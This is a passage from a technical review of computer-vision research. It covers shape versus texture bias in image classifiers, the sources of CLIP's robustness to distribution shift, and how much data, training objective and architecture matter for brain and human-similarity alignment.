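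The training objective had a smaller effect. Among the ResNet-50s, shape bias ranged from 14.4% to 37.0% across five objectives. SimCLR, which trains a network to produce similar representations for differently altered copies of an image, scored highest. But an ordinary label-predicting network trained with SimCLR's augmentations scored 40.4%, so the augmentations probably explain SimCLR's high score better than its objective does.

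Architecture did not make much difference either. A ResNet-50 with every convolution replaced by local attention, which weights nearby positions by their content, had a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the convolutional version. Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system ranged from 14.9% to 36.7%. But the range of architectures was narrow. Like convolution, local attention restricts each operation to a small neighbourhood, whereas the vision transformers that soon followed do not.

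Even networks that classified images by texture contained shape information. Hermann and colleagues trained linear probes on ImageNet networks to recover the shape and texture of the cue-conflict images, where chance accuracy was 6.25%. At AlexNet's last convolutional layer, accuracy was 77.9% for shape and 65.6% for texture. Near the end of ResNet-50, it was 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Shape then became harder to recover in the final stages of both networks. Texture bias therefore depends largely on which information reaches the output. Some of the shape information may exist before training, as it did in Hermann and Lampinen's untrained networks.

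### Larger training sets and newer models

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of distorted or unusual images. Larger training sets improved robustness more than newer architectures did. Standard networks trained on 14 million to 940 million images were more accurate on these tests than a small vision transformer trained on about one million.

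Shape bias also improved, though no model matched people. Vision transformers had a higher shape bias than most standard convolutional networks. The highest scores mostly came from adversarial training, which trains the network on images with tiny changes chosen to fool it. Among five ResNet-50s, the more intense the adversarial training, the higher the shape bias. But a high shape bias does not guarantee human-like robustness. The same networks became more vulnerable to random distortions, and rotating the images by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%.

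In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) reported the closest match yet to human shape and texture preferences. Their model was more than five times the size of the largest earlier vision transformer of its kind. They present the closer match as a benefit of scale, but larger models also tend to be trained on larger datasets.

Larger models do not always have a stronger shape bias. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that an 8-billion-parameter CLIP model had a significantly lower shape bias than its 5-billion-parameter predecessor, despite being more accurate. CLIP models built on ResNets also had a far lower shape bias than those built on transformers, so training a model to match images to captions does not produce a strong shape bias in every architecture.

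*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, have a higher shape bias than the image encoders inside them. It also cites findings that rewording the question can shift this bias within limits. Since rewording doesn't change the trained weights, shape bias in these models depends on the question as well as on training.

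Their own experiments pit the coarse structure of one image (its low spatial frequencies) against the fine detail of another. This differs somewhat from pitting shape against texture, because fine detail includes sharp edges. People chose the coarse image 79.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for InternVL3.5-8B, 55.8% for Qwen3.5-9B and 44.1% for Gemma-4-12B. Asking Gemma-4-12B directly for the coarse image raised its score only to 56.5%. Despite their very large training sets, these models differ in their preferences, and none chose the coarse image as often as people did.

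### Does the test show what a network uses?

The cue-conflict test measures whether a network classifies an image by texture or by shape when the two disagree, which they rarely do in real photographs. A network might classify by fur whenever fur and outline conflict, yet lose little accuracy on normal cats when the fur is smoothed away. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that researchers had confused this preference with reliance, which is how much a network's accuracy depends on a feature.

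They also found three problems in the design of the original test. The texture images contain colour and fragments of shape as well as texture. Style transfer spreads the texture across the whole picture, including the background, so a network that adds up local evidence receives far more of it for the texture's category. The icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

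Burgert and colleagues instead removed one feature at a time from 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories. To disrupt global shape, they cut each image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the squares. A 6×6 grid disrupted local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges, and colour by converting the image to greyscale. Twenty people and twelve networks classified the results, and the people chose from written category names this time. Each score is accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals:

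| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy on images with little texture, but only 28% on images cut into small squares that were then shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape. The pattern held for 88% of ImageNet's thousand classes, with exceptions such as corn and zebra.

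Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the squares. To test the effect of these edges, the researchers drew the same grid lines over unshuffled images. With an 8×8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 0.54 on images with only the lines added and 0.07 on shuffled images. The lines alone therefore lower the score considerably, though shuffling lowers it much more.

A more serious difficulty is that shuffling may simply destroy more useful information than smoothing does. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to match the damage. They described each image with a fixed set of hand-designed features and calculated $J$, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. Their damage score is

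$$\mathrm{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

If altering the images lowers $J$ from 2.0 to 1.2, the damage score is 0.4. Jiang and colleagues compared blurring, which suppresses texture, with smooth warping, which distorts shape, at similar damage scores. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. This reverses Burgert and colleagues' conclusion.

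Jiang and colleagues' reply also has weaknesses. Blurring weakens edges as well as texture. In their own check, a measure of edge preservation fell to 0.567 of its original value, so some of the loss they attribute to texture may be a loss of shape. Warping leaves neighbouring parts of an object joined, while shuffling separates them, so the two studies disrupted different aspects of shape. The damage score also depends on hand-designed features that may not capture what a network or a person needs to recognise an object. It is still unsettled which feature convolutional networks rely on most.

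*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) criticises both the scoring and the images. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20% right, even though the second recognises both cues far better. Many of the images are also hard to read. When people were asked to name the texture, their agreement was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect.

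The replacement test has 6,000 images that each isolate one cue. They come from ten categories defined mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten defined mainly by texture, such as brain coral. Each image scores one divided by the rank of the correct label among all the network's guesses, so a rank of 2 gives 1/2 and a rank of 100 gives 1/100. The score for each cue is the average of these values. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the original test and 0.49, or almost no preference, on the new one. But the new test measures shape and texture on different categories, so it does not put them in direct competition.

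### Changing the training under the newer tests

These tests give different estimates of how much an ordinary convolutional network uses texture, but training changes the results on the newer ones too. Kim and colleagues compared 32 ResNet-50s, one with basic training and the rest with various additions. All four groups of methods expected to encourage the use of shape did so significantly on their new images, but only two did on the cue-conflict images. Adversarial training had no significant effect on the new test, which suggests that the high shape bias it produced in 2021 came at least partly from the cue-conflict images.

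Burgert and colleagues' results for two ResNet-50s are similar. The modern training recipe, which used more varied augmentations and ran for much longer, raised the score under local shuffling from 28% to 62%. However, some of these augmentations erase or replace patches of the training images, so part of the gain could come from training on images that resemble the test images.

In the same study, Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s from scratch, with the same two simple augmentations, on five medical datasets and five sets of aerial or satellite images. Compared with networks trained on everyday photographs, those trained on medical images tended to depend more on colour, while those trained on aerial or satellite images depended more on texture. This makes sense, since a tissue stain can be identified by its colour and a field by its surface. The labels and dataset sizes differed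 too, so the images may not explain the whole effect. Networks trained on ImageNet first were less affected by the loss of texture or colour in aerial images than those trained from scratch.

Changing the training targets can shift a classifier's preference from texture towards shape, even when the photographs stay the same. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained a ResNet-34 on ordinary colour photographs to match the predictions of another network. That network had been trained on recordings from an event camera, which registers only changes in brightness and so captures edges more reliably than surfaces. The ResNet-34's shape bias moved much closer to the human level. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 73.9% to 69.7% when it also learned from the true labels, and to 53.5% when it did not.

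In Burgert and colleagues' comparison, hundreds of millions of extra training images were neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to keep most of its accuracy under local shuffling. DeiT, a transformer trained only on ImageNet, kept 73% of its accuracy, close to the 76% kept by a CLIP model trained on 400 million captioned images. An EfficientNet, a convolutional network whose training had drawn on 300 million additional images, kept only 24%. These models differ in both augmentation and architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either.

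## Why do CLIP models cope better with unfamiliar kinds of images?

CLIP models keep more of their accuracy than ordinary classifiers when the test images change, for instance from photographs to drawings. The original models, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), learned from 400 million captioned images from the internet. CLIP turns images and captions into vectors, and its training uses a contrastive objective to move each image's vector closer to its own caption's vector than to other captions' vectors. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the image's vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the categories.

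An ImageNet classifier has different training images, a different objective and no captions. Any of these could explain the difference in robustness.

### Effective robustness

Researchers usually test robustness on variants of ImageNet. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs collected using the original procedure, and ObjectNet shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions.

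A model that does better on ImageNet usually does better on the variants too, so a high score on sketches may only mean that the model is good in general. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduced effective robustness to separate the two:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ is model $f$'s accuracy on ImageNet, $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ is its accuracy on the shifted test set, and $\beta$ is a curve fitted to many ImageNet-trained models that predicts $\mathrm{acc}_2$ from $\mathrm{acc}_1$. Suppose ImageNet-trained models that score 75% on ImageNet score 63% on ImageNet-V2, so $\beta(75\%)=63\%$. If a CLIP model also scores 75% on ImageNet but scores 69% on ImageNet-V2, its effective robustness is $69-63=6$ points.

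Converting both accuracies to log-odds, $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, turns the curve into a straight line. If the line has a slope of 1 and passes through the point in the example, it predicts that an ImageNet model with 85% accuracy will score about 76% on ImageNet-V2. That model loses 9 points instead of 12, but its effective robustness is zero.

### Testing five possible causes

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of CLIP's effective robustness: the size of its training set, the distribution of its training images, the captions it learned from, the text prompts it uses at test time, and its contrastive objective.

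Earlier experiments had ruled out dataset size as the explanation. Models trained on random subsets of a dataset were less accurate, but they stayed on the same line relating accuracy on familiar images to accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and labels. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, but the standard dataset leaves out the text that accompanied them. The researchers started with a 2011 ImageNet release listing the web addresses of 14,197,122 images. Keeping only Flickr images in the standard thousand categories left 642,147. They then removed images that were missing from the standard training set, along with text containing profanity, and collected the title, description and tags of the rest. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 images. The text includes the category name for 94%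 of them.

Fang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on these images twice, once with the captions as part of a CLIP model and once with the labels as an ordinary classifier. The CLIP model scored 31.5% on ImageNet and the classifier 48.7%, but for most of the shifted test sets, both fell on roughly the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on the shifted images. Neither came close to the original CLIP's robustness. They also tried starting with the original CLIP's text encoder, which had learned from 400 million captions. This improved accuracy but not effective robustness.

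Fang and colleagues then switched to images from YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million captioned Flickr images. CLIP models trained on this set do show effective robustness. They trained a vision transformer on the images alone, using SimCLR, and then trained it to classify the 1.7 million images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet category. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. The two had similar effective robustness, and both had more than models trained on ImageNet.

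To test the prompts, they ran more than a hundred experiments with different templates and category names, including templates made of random words. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. Random guessing can have the same effect. Suppose a model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 63% on ImageNet-V2 replaces half of its answers with random guesses. Its scores fall to about 37.5% and 31.5%. For a model that scores 37.5% on ImageNet, the line in the earlier example predicts only 25.4% on ImageNet-V2, so the model has gained about 6 points of effective robustness even though it is less accurate on both datasets.

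Finally, networks trained on ImageNet with various contrastive objectives had little or no effective robustness. The remaining explanation was the distribution of the training images. Fang and colleagues concluded that captions help indirectly, by making it possible to train on varied images that nobody has labelled.

These experiments are good evidence that neither captions nor a contrastive objective is enough to make a model robust. They are weaker evidence about what makes one training distribution better than another. ImageNet and YFCC both draw heavily on Flickr, but they differ in which photographs they include, what those photographs show and how often each thing appears.

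### Had CLIP already seen similar images?

A test set that is unfamiliar to an ImageNet model may be familiar to CLIP, because CLIP is trained on web images, which include many drawings. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, compared with 0.04% in the ImageNet training set. CLIP was also more accurate on sketches that resembled its training images, with accuracy ranging from 35% on the least similar sketches to up to 69% on those with duplicates.

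To measure how much CLIP's accuracy on sketches depends on similar training images, researchers retrained CLIP without the LAION images most similar to the test sketches. For each sketch, they deleted every LAION image that was more similar to it than the closest ImageNet training image was. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, but a model trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on the standard ImageNet test would be expected to score only about 14%.

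This result rules out close matches as the main explanation, but the procedure left many other sketches in the training set. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, the procedure might remove similar sketches of dogs and leave sketches of cats. CLIP could still have learned from the remaining sketches what sketches look like in general.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested the effect of removing whole styles from the training data. The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural images, renditions or ambiguous, mostly by whether the picture kept fine texture. They used most of these labels to train classifiers to sort the remaining images. Renditions made up an estimated 14% of a deduplicated version of LAION, compared with about 1% of ImageNet. They also made up at least 6.4% of a dataset from the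 2023 study that left out close matches to six test sets at once.

They then trained the same CLIP architecture on different sets of 57 million images:

| Training images | Average accuracy on photographs | Average accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6% | 40.7% |

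Removing renditions from the training data nearly halved accuracy on renditions but barely changed accuracy on photographs. The relative drop in accuracy was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle unfamiliar styles therefore came from having seen those styles.

Natural images still helped a little with renditions. Models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. The model trained only on natural images also kept its effective robustness on shifted sets of photographs, such as ObjectNet and ImageNet-V2, so training on drawings cannot explain that part of CLIP's advantage.

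### The choice of reference

Effective robustness treats ImageNet as the familiar test set, which puts ImageNet models at a disadvantage. They do especially well on ImageNet because they trained on similar images, so the line predicts high scores for them elsewhere. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared ImageNet models with YFCC models on ImageNet-V2. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the reference, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the reference was a test set drawn from YFCC.

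Shi and colleagues proposed using both accuracies to predict the third. The line becomes a plane, and effective robustness is the height above it:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f),\mathrm{acc}_2(f))$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ now refer to test sets that match the two training distributions. On four shifted test sets, the average effective robustness of CLIP models trained on LAION fell from 5.96 points to 0.00. For models trained on YFCC, it fell from 2.59 to 0.77. The predictions also improved greatly. For models trained on ImageNet, LAION or a mixture, the share of variance explained on ImageNet-R rose from 0.216 to 0.982.

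CLIP can still be better at recognising sketches, but its accuracy on them is about what one would predict from its accuracy on images like those it trained on. Renditions are common in LAION, so the LAION test set probably contains some, and accuracy on it may already reflect some ability to recognise them. This fits the experiments on style. With ImageNet as the only reference, the LAION models had an advantage of about 9 points on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which are made up mainly of renditions, but only 4.2 on ObjectNet and 1.4 on ImageNet-V2.

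The two-reference measure depends on the two familiar test sets being more like each other than like the shifted one. It also requires knowing what every model was trained on, so it cannot be used for models with private training data, including the original CLIP.

### Architecture, model size and categories

In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) argued that architecture, model size, image resolution and the set of categories all have substantial effects, disputing the idea that only the training distribution matters. They built JANuS, a collection of captioned and labelled images from ImageNet, OpenImages, LAION and YFCC that covers 100 categories, and trained more than 25 models on it. They also analysed over 650 published models.

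A ResNet-50 trained with ordinary labels on 2.4 million images was as robust as a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million. All 2.4 million images were chosen for the 100 categories in the test, while CLIP's training data covered far more categories. The result still shows that a model can become robust without captions or an enormous dataset.

Feuer and colleagues measured average accuracy on the shifted test sets without subtracting what standard accuracy predicts, so some of their comparisons are hard to relate to those of Fang and colleagues. For instance, VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014, scored 25% on sketches, while VOLO, a much newer transformer-based design, scored 55%. Both were trained only on ImageNet. Part of that gap comes from VOLO's higher accuracy in general. But Feuer and colleagues found that the gains were not proportional to standard accuracy, and that some newer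 architectures no longer followed the earlier trend relating standard accuracy to accuracy on shifted test sets.

Four of their models allow a comparison of data and architecture together. Each trained on about 1.2 million images, and all took the same 100-category tests:

| Architecture | Training images | Standard accuracy | Average accuracy on shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 95.6% | 50.5% |
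| ResNet-50 | JANuS | 90.8% | 65.5% |
| Small vision transformer | ImageNet | 94.2% | 47.4% |
| Small vision transformer | JANuS | 82.3% | 46.4% |

Switching from ImageNet to JANuS made the ResNet-50 less accurate on standard images but 15 points more accurate on shifted ones, which is strong evidence that training data matters. The transformer became no more accurate on shifted images, although its accuracy dropped much less between standard and shifted images. The two architectures differed by 3 points with ImageNet and 19 with JANuS, so the effect of architecture depended on the data. The switch also reduced the number of training categories from 1,000 to 100, which may account for some of these differences.

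Model size had a smaller and less consistent effect. Larger models were generally more robust, but they could be less robust than smaller ones when trained on the smallest datasets.

The choice of categories can change which training method appears better. Among published models trained on fewer than 400 million images, those trained on captions were more robust than ordinary classifiers on 100 varied categories, but had no reliable advantage on all 1,000 ImageNet categories or on 100 breeds of dog. One CLIP model trained on YFCC had a standard accuracy of 74.1% on the varied categories and 8.6% on the dogs. Captions on the internet often don't name a dog's breed.

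*CLIMP* (2026) reports a more recent architectural effect, from replacing CLIP's transformers with Mamba, which processes its input in sequence while updating a compact internal state. On ImageNet-O, a set of images from outside the standard thousand categories, Mamba models trained on 12 million captioned images outperformed a CLIP model trained on 167 times as many. The paper presents this as direct evidence that architecture can matter more than the amount of data, but the result comes from a single test set, and the two systems differ in more than architecture. Across five ImageNet variants, the best Mamba model averaged 35.2%, only 2 points more than the best transformer baseline, and these scores are not adjusted for standard accuracy.

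### What captions contribute

Captions may help with problems other than a change of style. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) studied the imbalance in web datasets, which contain many images of some things and very few of others. A classifier tends to do badly on rare categories and to predict common ones too often. CLIP also does better on concepts that are common in its training data, but the relationship is weaker than for ordinary classifiers.

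One reason is CLIP's training objective. An ordinary ImageNet classifier always chooses among all 1,000 categories. CLIP only has to match the images and captions in its current batch, and a batch of 1,024 ImageNet-Captions images contains about 600 categories. Many common categories are therefore absent when CLIP learns about a rare one. Wen and colleagues imitated this by training an ordinary classifier with a random subset of categories at each step. Its bias towards common categories fell sharply, to about the level of a CLIP model trained on captions that only named the category. Using about 100 categories at a time worked best on this dataset.

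More descriptive captions and a larger training set each reduced CLIP's bias further and made it more accurate. So captions and the contrastive objective can matter for robustness to imbalance even if they add little effective robustness when the images change. The two kinds of robustness are easy to confuse because both concern how well a model handles things it has rarely seen.

In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) compared training with and without captions on a much larger scale. They trained CLIP models on 2 billion captioned images from the MetaCLIP web dataset, and image-only models on the same images. They trained the image-only models with DINOv2, which trains a network to represent different views of the same image in similar ways. Both kinds of model were vision transformers with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

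To compare the representations, Fan and colleagues froze each vision model, connected it to the same language model and trained the combination to answer questions about images. With 2 billion parameters, CLIP averaged 53.0 across 16 benchmarks and the image-only model averaged 50.8. CLIP mostly stopped improving after 3 billion parameters, while the image-only models kept improving and overtook it at 5 billion. By contrast, image-only models trained on ImageNet did not improve as they grew from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters.

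The largest remaining difference was in reading text and charts, where the 2-billion-parameter CLIP model scored 36.1 and the image-only model 26.8. Fan and colleagues then trained the image-only model on just the 1.3% of images that contained charts, tables or documents, repeating them so that it processed the same total number of images. Its score on text and charts rose to 40.4, so changing the mix of images improved reading more than adding captions did. Its overall average rose to 53.7, also higher than CLIP's, but its score on general questions fell from 72.8 to 70.7.

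This is consistent with Fang and colleagues' conclusion, but it's only indirect evidence about robustness, because the benchmarks measure how useful a representation is rather than how useful it remains when the images change. Language also had some influence on the image-only models, since MetaCLIP used captions to select and balance its images. The training method mattered too. Models trained on the same images to fill in missing patches were better than the DINOv2 models at reading text but worse at the other tasks.

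### Is "diversity" an explanation?

Fang and colleagues attributed CLIP's robustness to a "more diverse" training distribution but did not define or measure diversity. It could mean more websites, more styles, more categories or more varied pictures of the same thing. Later experiments varied some of these separately.

*Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) compared CLIP models trained on six web sources, with at most 15 million images in most experiments, and found that no source was best on every test. Images from Shutterstock, a stock-photo site, gave the best results on sketches. Images from the discussion site Reddit gave the most effective robustness on ObjectNet, meaning the highest accuracy relative to what accuracy on ImageNet would predict. On ImageNet-V2, accuracy rose with ImageNet accuracy along the same line for all six sources.

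Mixing data sources did not combine their strengths, as it should have if diversity in this sense made models robust. A model trained on 7.5 million images each from YFCC and LAION had an effective robustness between those of models trained on 15 million images from either source alone. A model trained on all 30 million images also fell between them. Averaging the outputs of a YFCC model and a LAION model gave the same intermediate result as training one model on the mixture. Adding a source can therefore reduce the robustness that a better source provides.

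Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, gave diversity a more precise meaning: the number of visual styles in the training data. They added clip art, paintings and other styles to a base of mostly natural photographs while keeping the total number of images similar, then tested CLIP on sketches of a fixed group of categories:

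| Training images | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other categories on the answer list | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of categories not on the answer list | 36.9% |
| The same, plus sketches of the tested categories | 44.3% |

Training on more styles of image improved accuracy on sketches even when none of those styles was sketching. But including sketches of some categories slightly reduced accuracy on sketches of the others, perhaps because CLIP had learned to associate sketches with the categories that were sketched in its training data. Some styles also helped much more than others, and a few slightly reduced accuracy. The number of styles is therefore a poor measure of diversity unless we also consider how the styles relate to the test images.

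The gains came with changes in CLIP's representations. Kempf and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break CLIP's activations down into many features, each active only occasionally. They then compared the most important features for the same category in different styles. After training on more styles, the overlap between these features rose by 4.1 percentage points for sketches and 7.1 for clip art.

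CLIP recognised 50.7% of quick doodles in categories it had seen doodled, but only 1.7% in other categories. Removing the names of styles from the captions brought the final representations of doodles closer to those of other pictures, but accuracy on the unseen categories remained below 2%. CKA showed that the middle layers still represented doodles differently. Similar representations at the last layer were not enough if the network had processed the two styles separately until then.

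Ordinary classifiers also improved when trained on more image styles, but CLIP remained more robust. Kempf and colleagues suggest that richer captions may explain the difference. This seems to conflict with Fang and colleagues' finding that captions added no effective robustness, although the two studies used different training images and tests.

Comparing existing web datasets reveals much less about diversity, because they tend to contain the same styles. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested four CLIP models of the same size trained on different web datasets. Their failure rates on ImageNet-R ranged only from 6.3% to 9.5%, though the rates differed more on images with altered colours or brightness. The paper suggests that robustness to artistic styles is largely independent of the training data. A simpler explanation is that all four datasets contained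 plenty of art. The seven CLIP models that Mahner and colleagues compared had likewise all trained on similar kinds of web images.

How well a network copes with drawings and paintings depends on whether its training data include the tested style, or related styles from which it can learn shared features. This is a more specific explanation than "diversity". For photographs, "diversity" is still mostly a name for an unknown cause. CLIP kept its advantage on ObjectNet and similar test sets after Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the renditions from the training data, so something about the remaining web photographs must matter. One possibility is that they show each kind of object in more varied ways. Wen and colleagues found that this variety reduced bias towards common categories when the number of images stayed the same, but they did not test whether it also produces effective robustness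 on photographs taken from unusual angles or against unusual backgrounds.

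## Does data or architecture explain the differences between vision models?

Other studies compare vision models on broader measures than texture bias or robustness: how well their activations predict brain activity, how closely they agree with people about which objects are alike, or how much of their representation recurs in other models. These studies cover many architectures and datasets, and they seem to disagree about how much the data matter.

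### Predicting brain activity

*What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2021) compared 72 models on how well they predicted activity in 16 regions of the human visual system. Differences in training task had clear effects, but even stark differences in architecture, such as the absence of convolution, had very little.

A larger follow-up by the same group, *A large-scale examination of inductive biases* (2024), used 224 models in controlled comparisons of architecture, objective and training images. Mahner and colleagues cite it as one of several studies in which data and objective often mattered more than architecture when other factors were controlled. But Conwell and colleagues warned that the usual way of linking models to brains may be too flexible to distinguish between the models.

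The linear map usually used to compute an encoding score can ignore most of what a network represents and amplify the small part that improves the score, so two very different networks can get the same score.

*System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) tested whether prediction scores can reveal the brain's architecture, using networks of known architecture in place of the brain. The study used six candidate networks to predict the responses of 3,000 units in each layer of a target network. One candidate had the same architecture and training data as the target. With linear regression, this candidate usually scored highest, but for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, a network with a different architecture did. A researcher relying on these scores could have wrongly concluded that ResNet18 has feedback connections, as CORnet-S does.

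CKA, which involves no fitting, identified the right candidate for every target. But it did no better than regression when no candidate matched the target exactly. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 vision transformers as models of ResNet34, which is convolutional. The two families did not differ significantly at 7 of its 18 layers with CKA, or at 6 with regression. These were ideal conditions, without the noise of real brain recordings.

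So linear fitting only partly explains why brain scores barely change with architecture. All these networks were trained on ImageNet, and different architectures may really learn similar representations from the same images. Either way, similar scores are weak evidence that the architectures work alike.

Some benchmarks also leave the best models little room to improve. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) reports that, with linear prediction, the best vision models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as other people's brain activity did, in almost every region tested. Differences between models that score this high are weak evidence of which is more like a brain.

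### Agreement with human similarity judgements

Similarity judgements let researchers compare networks with people without fitting anything. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, used judgements about THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. People saw three images at a time and picked the odd one out. For a network, the researchers calculated the cosine similarity between each pair of representations and counted the image outside the most similar pair as the odd one out. For example, if the similarity is 0.8 between a dog and a wolf but 0.2 between a teapot and either animal, the teapot is the odd one out.

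A network's score is how often it agrees with the person. Random guessing would score 33.3%, and the highest achievable score is about 67.2% because people often disagree with each other.

Architecture made almost no difference among 16 convolutional networks trained with the same objective. For example, Inception-V1 scored 50.4% and NASNet-L 51.7%, although their ImageNet accuracies were 73.6% and 80.8%. The number of parameters did not matter either.

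The training objective mattered more. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with the standard objective scored 50.9%. Training with label smoothing, which rewards a network for being slightly less than certain of the right label, gave 45.8%, and training with a variant called cosine softmax gave 52.8%. Among ResNet-50s trained without labels, SimCLR scored 47.3%, while one trained to solve jigsaw puzzles made from photographs scored 39.6%.

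For the effect of data, the closest comparison is between vision transformers with the same architecture and objective but different versions of ImageNet:

| Vision transformer | Trained on ImageNet-1k | Trained on ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|
| Small, 32-pixel patches | 40.3% | 46.2% |
| Base, 32-pixel patches | 37.5% | 44.7% |
| Base, 16-pixel patches | 38.3% | 44.6% |

Using ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet-1k added 6 to 7 points. But ImageNet-21k has more than ten times as many images and about twenty times as many categories, so size, composition and labels all changed.

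These transformers scored far lower than the convolutional networks, but the two groups also had different training recipes, which could explain much of the gap. Label smoothing alone lowered a ResNet-50's score by about five points. The evidence that architecture doesn't matter therefore comes only from convolutional networks.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also fitted a linear map from each network's representation to the human judgements and tested it on objects left out of the fitting. This narrowed some of the differences between objectives. For example, the gap between the ResNet-50 trained with cosine softmax and the one trained with a penalty on large outputs shrank from 5.2 points to 2.5.

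Fitting had the opposite effect on one comparison of datasets. Before fitting, a large CLIP transformer scored 46.7% and an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 51.0%. After fitting, CLIP scored 60.6% and the ResNet-50 scored 56.1%. CLIP's activations evidently contained information that people use to judge similarity, but that information did not dominate the original distances between images. The experiments on easy and hard features also showed that a network can represent a feature well even when the feature accounts for little of the variance in its activations.

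After fitting, every model trained on captioned web images beat every model trained on ImageNet. So did a very large transformer trained on three billion labelled images, which suggests that captions were not essential. The choice of web dataset made very little difference, as the web-trained models all scored about 60% to 61.5%, although their datasets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images.

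EcoSet is a dataset designed to resemble human experience and produce more human-like vision, but an AlexNet trained on it scored lower after fitting (51.3%) than one trained on ImageNet (53.8%).

These fitted scores can pick out the wrong model. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgements, then used each model to generate artificial answers as inconsistent as people's. When they fitted all 20 models from scratch to each set of artificial answers, the model that had generated the answers predicted them best less than 80% of the time, even with millions of trials.

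That is much better than the 5% expected by chance, but the errors were systematic, and some models tended to be picked as the best match for data that others had produced. The map has a weight for every pair of units, so a layer of 1,000 units requires fitting a million weights. Avitan and Golan traced the errors mainly to the way fitting rearranges a model's geometry and to the number of dimensions the fitted activations occupy.

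A one-point lead after fitting may therefore mean nothing. The gap between the web-trained and ImageNet-trained models is harder to dismiss because it was at least three points and appeared in both convolutional networks and transformers.

### Changing only the images

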